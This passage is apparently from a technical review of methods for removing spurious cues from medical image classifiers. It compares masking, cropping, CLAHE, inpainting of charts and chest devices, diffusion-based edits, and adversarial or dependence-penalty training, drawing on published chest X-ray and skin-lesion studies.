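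Sutariya and Petersen directly compared masking, cropping and CLAHE, using the patient's race as the cue. Masking and cropping might remove this cue by excluding tissue outside the lungs, while CLAHE might remove it by changing the grey levels, which alone are enough to predict race.

For CLAHE, suppose a tile of the image has $N$ pixels and $L$ possible grey levels, and let $h(j)$ be the count at level $j$ after clipping, with the excess shared among all levels. A pixel at level $k$ then moves to

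$$T(k)=\frac{L-1}{N}\sum_{j\le k}h(j).$$

Without clipping, a pixel's new value depends only on how many pixels in its tile are at least as dark, so two copies of an X-ray that differ only in brightness or contrast would come out the same. Clipping weakens this effect. Sutariya and Petersen set the clip limit at 2, which in common software means twice the average count per histogram bin. Even full equalisation would not change shapes or positions, so it could not hide a cue in the patient's build or posture.

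They trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, to recognise chest diseases in MIMIC-CXR, an archive from a Boston hospital. The internal test set had 1,430 X-rays, chosen so that each of four racial and ethnic groups had 35 positive cases of each disease label. The external test used 51,627 X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset. For masking, they widened the CheXmask outlines by 60 pixels on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid. They applied each edit to both the training and test images and repeated every run five times. To measure how much information about race each network held, they trained a probe on its encoder.

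The table gives the average AUROCs. The last column is the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups on the external data.

| Edit | Race, internal | Race, external | Diagnosis, internal | Diagnosis, external | Gap between groups, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
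| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

On the external data, masking brought race prediction closest to chance but also reduced diagnostic performance the most. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, it removed about 46% of the race signal and 19% of the diagnostic signal. Cropping removed about 24% of the race signal and less than 2% of the diagnostic signal, which is why Sutariya and Petersen recommend it. CLAHE made almost no difference to either.

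On X-rays from the training hospital, race prediction hardly changed under any edit, so the encoders seem to have kept nearly all their information about race. The paper does not mention training a separate probe for CheXpert. If one probe trained on MIMIC-CXR produced both scores, the drop on CheXpert may mean only that this probe transferred less well, and training a probe on CheXpert images might have removed the drop.

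These figures also do not show that any of the networks used race to make a diagnosis. Masking reduced the encoding of race the most but did not change the gap between groups. The gap was slightly smaller with CLAHE, even though the encoding was unchanged. Four conditions are too few to establish a pattern, and Sutariya and Petersen give no error bars for the gaps, but the results do not resemble the steady relation that Brown and colleagues looked for in their shortcut test. There may have been little encoding to remove. The network trained on unedited images predicted race at only 0.639, and its training already included several precautions against bias, such as using only frontal views and randomly rotating and flipping the images.

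### Classifying disease without the lungs

Masks can also remove the lungs, to test whether a classifier still recognises lung disease from the rest of the image. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test for five conditions on 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish archive, and for glaucoma on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from the Chákṣu collection.

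Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it at the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. A hollow in the middle of the disc, the cup, takes up too much of it in patients with the disease. The lungs and the optic disc were therefore the regions of interest. The researchers trained classifiers on five versions of each dataset:

- the full images
- images without the region, deleted along its outline
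- images without the region, deleted as a rectangle
- the region alone, cut along its outline
- the region alone, cut as a rectangle

They then tested every classifier on every version.

On the X-rays, all five classifiers did well when the test images were masked the same way as the training images. AUROCs for pleural effusion ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. The lowest AUROC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia in images with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed. A baseline that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the margins of the picture held more information than those three facts.

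Deleting only the lungs from an image leaves the heart visible, including any enlargement, and may leave fluid just outside the lungs' outline. Deleting the whole rectangle around the lungs removes most of the heart and any such fluid.

To check whether any legitimate signs remained, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 of the X-rays, 15 of each version. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. Both were in images with only the lungs themselves removed, and one was an enlarged heart still in view. The sample is small, and a network may detect real signs that a person misses. Even so, a network that reaches 0.74 or more on such images is probably relying at least partly on cues a radiologist would not accept as evidence.

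In the same study, the classifier trained on full X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs, where it scored close to chance for three conditions. Some of that failure must come from the unfamiliar input, so the result does not prove that the classifier ignored the lungs. A pair of lungs on a black background looks far less like a full X-ray than an X-ray with the lungs removed does. The network's representations also differed more from those of the full images when only the lungs were shown. Their average similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.90 for images without lungs, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

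The same problem is worse in their external test. They tested all the classifiers, including those trained on masked images, on full images from other archives. The table shows the average AUROCs.

| Training images | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Enlarged heart | Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
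| Only region, rectangle | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Only region, outline | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| No region, outline | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| No region, rectangle | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Classifiers trained on the lungs alone scored nearly as low as those trained without the lungs, with pneumothorax the only clear exception. But the lung-only training images contained no hearts, shoulders or printed letters, while every test image did. The low scores therefore reflect both the information removed by masking and the mismatch between training and test images, and the study design cannot separate the two effects. Sutariya and Petersen cite these results as agreeing with their own external drop under masking. Their test is fairer because they masked the external images too, and the loss there was 0.046.

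### How a mask adds a cue of its own

Classifiers scored 0.68 on the full eye photographs and 0.78 on the disc alone. Those trained and tested without the disc scored 0.58 when the researchers deleted it along its outline and 0.44, about chance level, when they deleted a rectangle containing it. A developer could easily conclude that masking everything except the disc had removed distractions and made the network use the right region.

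Sourget and colleagues then widened the masks in only one of the two classes, healthy or glaucoma, to test whether the size of the visible area affected the predictions. For the classifier trained on the disc alone, the AUROC reached 1.0 at the smallest widening they tried and stayed there. The classifier trained without the disc also scored higher as the blacked-out area in the glaucoma images grew, up to a point. A larger disc is not a sign of glaucoma, though doctors are prone to treating it as one. The widened masks also let in a rim of surrounding tissue, so size may not explain the whole effect, but the classifier had clearly learned more than the cup-to-disc ratio. Disc size varies between populations, so a network that relies on it could do worse for groups that are rare in the training data.

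Information theory shows why this can happen with any mask. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, studied the masks that researchers use to test heatmaps, but their formula holds generally. With $Y$ for the diagnosis, $m$ for the mask and $x'$ for the masked image,

$$I(x';Y)=I(x';Y\mid m)+I(m;Y)-I(m;Y\mid x').$$

The left side is all the information about the diagnosis in the masked image. The first term on the right is the information that the visible pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the developer wants. The second is the information in the mask's position, size and outline alone. The last term subtracts any information about the diagnosis that the mask would add to the masked image. If the fill is a solid black that never occurs inside the organ, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the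 last term is zero and the network receives all the information the mask contains about the diagnosis.

Rong and colleagues give the example of a task in which the network must classify an object's position as left or right. If a mask blacks out the object, the network can still classify every image correctly from the position of the black patch. A mask's outline can also reveal what the object is. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that blacking out sunglasses or an obelisk reduced accuracy much less than masking them with a method that depends less on the outline, because the silhouette was enough to recognise them.

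Disease changes the outline of an organ in much the same way. Fluid at the base of a lung hides its lower corner, so a mask that follows the visible lung leaves that corner out. *LungMend* (2026) deals with an extreme case, CT scans of severe tuberculosis, in which segmentation networks miss large regions of diseased lung. It completes the mask from the shapes of healthy lungs, using the rib cage as a guide because lung disease does not alter the ribs. The method is meant to improve segmentation, but a mask completed this way should also contain less information about the diagnosis.

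A mask can even reintroduce an artefact. *Analysing the effectiveness of a generative model for semi-supervised medical image segmentation* (2022) reports that segmentation networks often leave out bright areas in the lungs, such as medical devices. If a network cuts around a drain, the mask removes the drain's pixels but leaves a notch in the lung outline where the drain was.

Cropping to a rectangle hides most of the lung shape that a mask's outline would reveal, although the rectangle's proportions still depend on the lungs. Developers can check either edit by training a classifier on the masks alone, with no image inside them. An AUROC well above 0.5 means that the outlines predict the disease. This may partly reflect a real sign of disease, as when an enlarged heart pushes into the lung's outline, but it can also reflect segmentation errors that would not recur in another hospital's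 images.

### What the mask cuts away

An X-ray is a flat projection, so parts of the lungs lie behind the heart and diaphragm. Standard lung masks follow the visible edges of those organs and leave out the hidden parts. Bombiński, Szatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks*, measured the loss in 55 healthy people. They made synthetic X-rays by flattening CT scans from front to back, had two radiologists outline the lungs on them in the usual way, and compared the outlines with the full lungs on CT. The masks missed 27.3% of the lung volume on average, and 32.9% on the left, where the heart covers more of the lung. Disease in those regions is still faintly visible on an X-ray, but a tight mask blacks it out.

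Widening the mask recovers some of the loss. Miao and colleagues trained two standard networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, to recognise five lung abnormalities in 10,486 X-rays with no mask, a loose mask (50 pixels) and a tight mask (15 pixels).

| AUROC | No mask | Loose mask | Tight mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, average of five | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.786 |
| DenseNet121, average of five | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.777 |
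| ResNet50, pneumonia | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| DenseNet121, pneumonia | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.682 |

The differences are small, but both networks did worse with tight masks, especially on pneumonia. The loose mask also improved the separation of normal from abnormal X-rays with ResNet50, from 0.772 to 0.791, but not with DenseNet121. X-rays of the same patient could appear in both training and test sets, which inflates all the scores. The test images also came from the same archive as the training images, so the experiment can't show whether the tight mask removed signs of pneumonia or cues that accompany it.

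*Analysing the effectiveness of a generative model* reports that classifiers trained on unmasked CheXpert X-rays beat those trained on masked ones for every segmentation method it tried. It offers two explanations, that the masks were faulty and that other parts of the image contain useful information. That information may include shortcuts, so it remains unclear whether the unmasked classifiers did better by relying on them.

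Tests at several hospitals help show whether cropping lowers performance by removing shortcuts or by removing evidence of disease. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* compared networks trained on full X-rays with networks trained on crops of the lung region. Cropping made performance slightly worse at hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, but two of the networks did slightly better with it on patients from other countries. Manual inspection showed that the crops had kept the lungs, and the study suggests that the British losses came from removing shortcuts such as printed annotations. Losing evidence of disease should have lowered performance everywhere, so the mixed result fits the shortcut explanation, though the differences were marginal.

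The right margin width depends on the disease. Chapagai and colleagues drew a smooth outline around both lungs and the heart, extended it down into the recesses where fluid collects, and widened it by a further 2.5% of the image size. In three archives, the resulting region contained on average between 96% and 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as diseased. They used the region to score heatmaps and did not train classifiers on it, so its effect on diagnosis is unknown. Masking to this region would avoid most of the losses that a tight mask causes, but it would also keep every drain, pacemaker and wire that lies over the chest.

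## Painting out artefacts with generated tissue

Inpainting can remove the drains and wires that a lung mask leaves in place. It replaces only the artefact with generated tissue, so the rest of the image remains available for diagnosis. However, the developer must know which artefact to remove and where it is in every image, and a classifier may learn to recognise the generated tissue.

### From artefact to fill

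The developer first outlines the artefact. Software can find a colour chart by how far its colours differ from skin, but ink and wires usually need people or a trained segmentation network. For ISIC 2019, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, published outlines of dark corners in 9,187 images, rulers in 3,445 and ink in 621. They drew the ink and dark corners by hand and used a network for hair and rulers, correcting its output where necessary. In an earlier test on similar images, that network had labelled 98% of pixels correctly, but its outlines and the true ones shared only 65% of their combined area. Hairs and ruler marks cover so few pixels that a network can miss much of them and still label most pixels correctly.

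The next step is to widen the outline, because if a rim of the chart stays visible, the generator may extend the rim's colour into the hole and redraw the chart.

The developer then trains the generator on artefact-free images, cutting holes in them and penalising the difference between the fill and the original pixels. With $m$ now equal to 1 inside the hole and 0 outside, a generator $G$ turns an image $x$ into

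$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot G\big((1-m)\odot x,\;m\big).$$

Everything in $x'$ comes from the pixels outside the hole and the hole's shape, so the fill cannot recover evidence that the artefact covered. For example, if a drain crosses a small pneumothorax, the generator may paint healthy lung over the trapped air.

Artefact-free training images matter because generators also learn spurious correlations. Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. In their sample of real images, dark frames surrounded 25.1% of malignant lesions and 5.7% of benign ones. GANs trained separately on each class produced frames in 38.1% of malignant and 7.8% of benign images. The frames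 in the malignant images were large and black, while those in the benign images were barely visible. These GANs generated whole images, but an inpainting generator trained on the same archive could also paint a cue back into the area it fills.

Before using the fills, the developer cuts random holes in artefact-free images, fills them and checks that a classifier's predictions hardly change. Finally, the developer paints out the artefacts in the training set and retrains the classifier.

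### Colour charts in skin images

Nauta and colleagues followed these steps with 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from the ISIC archive. Charts appeared in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. The team trained one classifier on the original images and another on the same images with the charts painted out.

To test the classifiers, they painted charts out of benign test images and pasted charts into malignant ones. They discarded malignant images in which the pasted chart overlapped the lesion, leaving 361 of 492. They classified an image as malignant if its predicted probability of malignancy was at least 0.4. Sensitivity is the share of malignant images classified as malignant, and specificity is the share of benign images classified as benign.

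| Test images | Measure | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sensitivity | 0.902 | 0.868 |
| All | Specificity | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Benign, never had a chart | Specificity | 0.537 | 0.586 |
| Benign, chart in place | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Benign, chart painted out | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant, no chart | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Malignant, chart inserted | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

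A chart beside a malignant lesion made the original classifier miss about four cancers in five. The retrained classifier still missed almost half of the cancers with a chart. On the ordinary test set, its sensitivity was slightly lower and its specificity slightly higher, so those results barely reflected how differently the two classifiers treated charts.

The retrained classifier had a specificity of 0.993 on images whose charts had been painted out but only 0.586 on benign images that had never had a chart, so the higher figure needs some caution. Nauta and colleagues suggest that lesions photographed with charts may be easier to recognise as benign. The photographs with charts might also share a camera or clinic, in which case painting out the chart would leave other cues to their origin.

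### Why the chart still misled the retrained classifier

Because every chart had been painted out, the retrained classifier never saw one in training. The team suggests that it responded unreliably to charts at test time because they were unfamiliar. Filling the same spots with generated skin changed the predictions far less than pasting charts there, so the team ruled out the loss of useful skin beneath the charts as the explanation.

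The training method may have contributed, because the classifier's pretrained encoder was kept fixed and only the last layers were trained. The encoder presumably still responded to a bright patch of colour, and the edited training set contained no examples that would train those layers to ignore it.

A control with an unfamiliar object would help to test this explanation, but Nauta and colleagues did not include one. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) inserted red circles, which did not occur in its skin datasets, as well as familiar frames and rulers. If a red circle lowered the retrained classifier's malignancy scores as much as a chart did, unfamiliarity would be a good explanation.

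One remedy is to paint charts out in the clinic as well. The experiment that filled the spots where charts had been pasted was close to a test of this remedy with a perfect chart detector, and the result was encouraging. A real detector would miss some charts, though, and the retrained classifier's sensitivity for those patients would be 0.512.

Another remedy is to insert the artefact at random into both classes during training, so that the classifier learns that it is uninformative. Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, tested this with black frames and rulers on skin images. They chose insertion partly because removing artefacts can leave residues or create new artefacts. Insertion still counts as non-adaptive preprocessing, because the developer fixes the objects and the insertion rate in advance. They then inserted artefacts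 into every test image, using a separate set of frames, and counted how many predictions switched class. Across their experiments, which also included glasses on faces, random insertion during training cut the number of switches by a factor of two to more than fifty, with a negligible increase in errors. This is good evidence that a classifier can learn to ignore inserted objects, but weaker evidence that it will ignore real ones, which may look different and come with other cues.

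Random insertion alone would also leave some of the correlation between charts and benign images. If a developer pasted charts into half of the images that lacked one, charts would appear in 50% of malignant images and 73% of benign ones. Painting out the real charts first, then inserting new ones at the same rate in both classes, would remove the difference, but neither team tested that combination.

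### Drains and pacemakers

Much of the recent work on removing medical devices from X-rays uses diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove random noise from images. To edit an X-ray, the developer adds noise to it and then has the network remove the noise in small steps, steering each step toward the desired change.

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, steered the edit with a second classifier that recognised the artefact. Their method needs no outline of the artefact because, partway through the edit, it compares the edited image with the original and restricts further changes to regions that already differ. They trained the artefact classifier only on diseased patients, since a classifier that recognised chest drains partly by the pneumothorax would steer the edit toward removing both. They acknowledge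 that an edit may still change signs of disease.

They tested diagnostic classifiers on the edited images but did not retrain any classifiers on them. The classifiers had been trained on datasets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of diseased patients had the artefact. At 50%, the artefact was not correlated with disease. The table shows the average change in predicted probability when they removed or added the artefact.

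| Diagnosis and artefact | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant lesion, ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The last column is a useful control because a pacemaker doesn't help predict the label in balanced training data. The change of 0.12 there suggests that the edit altered something besides the pacemaker or that the classifier is sensitive to small changes of any kind. Most of the effect at 75% may therefore not come from a shortcut.

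Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach in *RadEdit*, removing the disease while keeping the drain. This creates images, rare in practice, in which a drain points to the wrong diagnosis. The developer supplies an "edit" mask over the pneumothorax and a "keep" mask over the drain. The model can make small adjustments everywhere else to avoid a visible seam. An existing method guided only by text had removed the drain along with the pneumothorax, because the two usually occur together in the training data.

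The real test set had only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, and editing produced 628. A standard classifier's accuracy was 93.3% on the real test set and 17.9% on the edited images. That drop could have come from flaws in the edits, so Pérez-García and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on other data to outline both pneumothoraces and drains. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, so most of the standard classifier's failure probably came from its reliance on drains. The second classifier's smaller drop could reflect a weaker reliance on drains or imperfect edits. They, too, used the edited images only for testing.

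*PCXR-Copilot* (Li, Girten and colleagues, 2026) removes devices from X-rays of children in intensive care and runs in the image viewer at Boston Children's Hospital. A segmentation network finds the devices, and a non-diffusion inpainting network fills the holes left by removing them. The first round of outlining devices in 1,000 training images took about 257 hours of work, partly because a typical image contained 19 devices. Even so, the segmentation network's Dice score was only 0.778.

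Inpainting reduced the average brightness difference between devices and nearby tissue from 29.3 to 9.6 grey levels on a 256-level scale. About a third of the contrast remained, and a network might still detect it. Results were worst for thin wires that the outlines had partly missed and for overlapping devices. Li and colleagues couldn't check whether the fills matched the hidden tissue, because there is no X-ray of the same child at the same moment without devices.

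The researchers checked a simple index of fluid in the lungs, based on average brightness. After editing, its rank correlation with the share of the lungs covered by devices fell from 0.126 to 0.049. The association was already weak, and the researchers did not train a diagnostic classifier on the edited images.

### Classifiers retrained on diffusion edits

*PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) removes devices from CheXpert images by changing a text description, without needing outlines of the devices. When the researchers added edited images to a classifier's training set, its accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.88 for pleural effusion and from 0.87 to 0.90 for an enlarged heart. But the test images came from the same archive, where devices still accompany disease. A classifier that stopped using devices would probably do no better on those images, and perhaps slightly worse, so the gains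 may come from more varied training images. The generator also learned from an archive in which devices and effusion occur together, so it could remove some of the effusion along with a device, although the paper shows examples in which the disease seems unchanged. To show that the classifier relied less on devices, the researchers would need a test set in which devices are equally common with and without disease, or more common without it.

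Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024) ran a more direct test in *MaskMedPaint*. They kept each skin lesion and repainted everything around it in the style of a second set of images, then trained on both the original and repainted images. Rulers were correlated with melanoma in the training data but not in the second set. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy, including that of one trained on images with everything except the lesion masked out.

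| Training images | Test images like the training set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.930 | 0.146 |
| Original and repainted | 0.746 | 0.344 |
| Lesion only | 0.671 | 0.385 |

Repainting helped, but no more than masking, which is much simpler. Both classifiers still did worse than chance on the second set. A likely reason is that the repainting did not control rulers directly. By the team's count, it added them to 39.3% of benign images and removed them from 46.9% of malignant ones, so much of the correlation between rulers and diagnosis remained. The text prompt also named the diagnosis, which could make the generated skin look different in each class.

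Repainting did better than masking on chest X-rays, where hospitals' images differ in overall contrast as well as markers. The AUROC at the second hospital was 0.546 with repainting, 0.490 with the original images and 0.459 with masking. All three are close to chance, so repainting was a small success at best.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) addressed a different spurious cue, the presence of another disease. They added one finding at a time to real X-rays and trained a classifier on both the original and edited images. Its AUROC rose by 1% to 11% for five of six findings in external tests, which is better evidence than a gain on the original archive.

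Cooke and colleagues also had two radiology readers examine 800 edits, and the readers judged 93% realistic. They also found an unintended enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of edits meant to add most other findings, and in 92% of those meant to add fluid in the lungs, where it is medically plausible. Because each edit added only one finding, the retrained classifier developed a new tendency to underestimate other diseases when one was present. The readers saw no unedited images for comparison, and Cooke and colleagues note that the edits may contain changes too subtle for people to see.

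### Traces of the edit

A classifier can use a trace of generated tissue that no radiologist can see, if that trace predicts the diagnosis. In the chart experiment, only benign training images contained generated skin, so the generated skin predicted a benign diagnosis as well as the chart had. Nauta and colleagues recognised this risk but found little evidence that the retrained classifier used the generated skin.

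The retrained classifier may have learned to associate generated skin with benign lesions. Filling random holes in images without charts lowered its sensitivity from 0.868 to 0.793 and raised its specificity from 0.586 to 0.632, as one would expect if it had. The original classifier's sensitivity also fell, perhaps because some holes covered part of the lesion, but only from 0.902 to 0.870. The difference between the two drops in sensitivity amounts to about 21 of 492 malignant images, so the effect is small, and a different set of random holes might give a different result.

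Many diffusion models also leave traces outside the hole they fill. Models such as Stable Diffusion compress the whole image with an autoencoder, edit the compressed version and expand it again. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, show that this weakens fine detail everywhere, including in regions the edit was meant to leave alone. They worked with everyday photographs and attributed 97% of the change outside the hole to the autoencoder. One detector of AI-generated images flagged 91% of real photographs that had passed through the autoencoder but had nothing painted in.

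The X-ray edits in *RadEdit*, *PRISM* and *RoentMod* all use an autoencoder of this kind. If a developer edited only the images with drains, this faint loss of detail could mark the same patients that the drains had marked. Resizing could also mark them. The system at Boston Children's Hospital takes X-rays up to about 2,450 pixels wide and shrinks them to 512 pixels before filling them. Drenkow and colleagues found that networks could recover an image's original size even after resizing.

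When Nebioglu and colleagues copied the original pixels back everywhere outside the hole, the accuracy of two commercial detectors fell from over 90% to about 55%, close to chance. Copying back is easy when the developer has an outline, but harder with text-guided edits that have no fixed boundary. The generated pixels inside the hole also remain, and detectors trained on such composites did somewhat better at spotting them.

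A developer can make the remaining trace less informative by filling random holes in images from both classes. Nauta and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. For the charts, it would mean filling holes in about 46% of malignant images, matching the size and position of those in benign images, and passing every image through the same resizing and compression. Generated skin would then be equally common in both classes, so its presence alone would no longer predict the diagnosis.

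## Training a representation to carry no information about the cue

Painting out an artefact requires its outline, which a diffuse cue doesn't have. Adversarial training and dependence penalties leave the image unchanged and instead change what the encoder learns from it. They need a cue label for every training image, such as "drain" or "no drain", but not the cue's position, so the same method can be used to remove information about a ruler, a scanner or the patient's sex.

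### A second head that predicts the cue

Brown and colleagues used gradient reversal to vary how strongly a network encoded age, but the technique was originally meant to remove a cue. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced it in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* to remove information about an image's source, so that a classifier trained on synthetic images, for example, would also work on real photographs.

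The network has one encoder and two heads, one for the disease and one for the cue. Each batch of images goes through three steps:

1. The encoder computes a representation of each image, and both heads make predictions from it.
2. The disease head's weights move in the direction that lowers the disease loss, and the cue head's weights move in the direction that lowers the cue loss.
3. The encoder's weights move in the direction that lowers the disease loss and raises the cue loss.

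The third step needs only one extra component, a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the cue head. This layer passes the representation on unchanged, but when the gradient comes back it multiplies it by $-\lambda$. With $a_i$ for the cue label and $q$ for the cue head, the encoder $f$ and the disease head $h$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(f(x_i)),\,y_i\big)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(q(f(x_i)),\,a_i\big),$$

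while $q$ minimises its own loss. The developer discards the cue head after training, so the clinic needs no cue labels.

The lowest average cross-entropy that any cue head can reach is $H(A\mid z)=H(A)-I(A;z)$, the uncertainty about the cue $A$ that remains once the representation $z$ is known. The data fix $H(A)$, so an encoder that raises this minimum lowers the mutual information $I(A;z)$. If the mutual information reaches zero, the representation is marginally invariant. This argument assumes a very good cue head, but Zhao and Gordon (2019) note in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that real cue heads have limited capacity, so training reaches only approximate independence.

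The result depends heavily on $\lambda$. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, a real sign is correct 85% of the time and a cue 95%. The table compares four possible representations, assuming both heads do as well as each representation allows. The last three columns give the total the encoder minimises.

| Representation encodes | Disease loss | Cue loss | Total, λ = 0.3 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 2 |
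|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and cue | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Cue only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sign only | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.28 | −0.06 | −0.54 |
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.69 |

The total is lowest for an encoder that keeps the cue when $\lambda$ is small, and for one that encodes nothing when $\lambda$ is large, because even the real sign helps to predict the cue. Among these four, encoding the sign alone gives the lowest total only when $\lambda$ is between about 0.59 and 1.26. These limits are illustrative, since real encoders can also learn mixtures of the four.

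### Splitting the representation in two

Another family of methods gives the cue a place of its own. The encoder's output consists of two parts, $z_1$ for the disease and $z_2$ for the cue, each with its own head, and a penalty $D$ discourages any statistical dependence between them. For each image, the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(h_1(z_1),y)+\ell(h_2(z_2),a)\big]+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2),$$

although $D$ itself has to be estimated over a whole batch. If $z_2$ captures the cue and $z_1$ is independent of $z_2$, then $z_1$ contains no information about the cue. This is marginal invariance again. In the clinic, only $z_1$ and the disease head matter.

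One choice for $D$ is distance correlation. For every pair of images in the batch, the developer computes how far apart their $z_1$ values are, and how far apart their $z_2$ values are. After centring both tables of distances so that their rows and columns average zero, call them $A$ and $B$. Then

$$D^2=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}^2}},$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the images in the batch. $D$ is high if images that are far apart in one part also tend to be far apart in the other. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the population value is zero only if the two parts are independent.

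Mutual information is harder to compute, so a third network $T$ estimates it. $T$ receives a $z_1$ and a $z_2$ and outputs a score. Some pairs come from the same image, and others are shuffled, so that the two parts come from different images. The estimate is the largest value that training can find for

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{same image}}[T]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T}\big].$$

If the parts are independent, real and shuffled pairs have the same distribution, and the highest estimate $T$ can reach is zero. Otherwise $T$ can score real pairs higher than shuffled ones. This estimator, known as MINE, gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the parts. It slows training because $T$ needs several updates for each update of the encoder.

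The third measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares two collections of points. With $k(u,v)$ as a measure of how similar two points are, and primes marking a second, independent draw from the same collection, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[k(u,u')]+\mathbb{E}[k(v,v')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)].$$

This formula adds the average similarity within each collection and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. With a suitable $k$, the result is zero only if the two collections have the same distribution.

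The penalty's effect depends on which collections the developer compares. Veitch and colleagues compare predictions for images with the cue against predictions for images without it, so a value of zero means the predictions are marginally independent of the cue. For class-conditional independence, they make the same comparison separately among diseased and healthy patients and add the results. Müller and Berens instead compare $z_1$ with $z_2$. This does not measure dependence, because if $z_1$ were an exact copy of $z_2$, the two would have the same distribution and the penalty would be zero.

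### The price of marginal invariance

Suppose a dataset has 100 patients with the cue and 100 without it. The disease affects 75 patients in the first group and 25 in the second, and every image contains enough information to tell whether the patient has it. A classifier whose answers are independent of the cue must call the same share $r$ of each group diseased.

If it calls 50 patients in each group diseased, it misses at least 25 of the 75 diseased patients with the cue and raises at least 25 false alarms among those without it. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its true prevalence and $r$, so

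$$e_{\text{cue}}+e_{\text{no cue}}\;\ge\;|0.75-r|+|r-0.25|\;\ge\;0.5.$$

The two groups are equally large, so the average error is at least 25%. Any value of $r$ from 0.25 to 0.75 gives this minimum, and values outside that range give a higher error. Zhao and Gordon prove in general that the error rates of the two groups sum to at least the difference in prevalence, whatever the encoder and head. When one group is much smaller than the other, the average error can look acceptable while the small group has most of the errors.

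Class-conditional invariance has no such cost, because a classifier that reads the perfect sign satisfies it and makes no errors.

Asking for both kinds of invariance is worse than asking for either. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if the prevalences differ, a representation that satisfies both contains no information about the diagnosis. They also show what approximate invariance allows. For yes-or-no answers, in each group,

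$$|\text{true-positive rate}-\text{false-positive rate}|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon+\rho}{\text{difference in prevalence}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the groups in the share of patients called diseased, and $\rho$ is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. A perfect classifier of the 200 patients has $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\rho=0$, which allows a value of 1. The classifier that calls 50 patients in each group diseased has $\varepsilon=0$ and $\rho=1/3$, which allows 2/3, exactly what it achieves. In their experiments on income and criminal-justice records, most of the trained encoders fell well below this limit, so the methods lost more diagnostic information than the theory requires.

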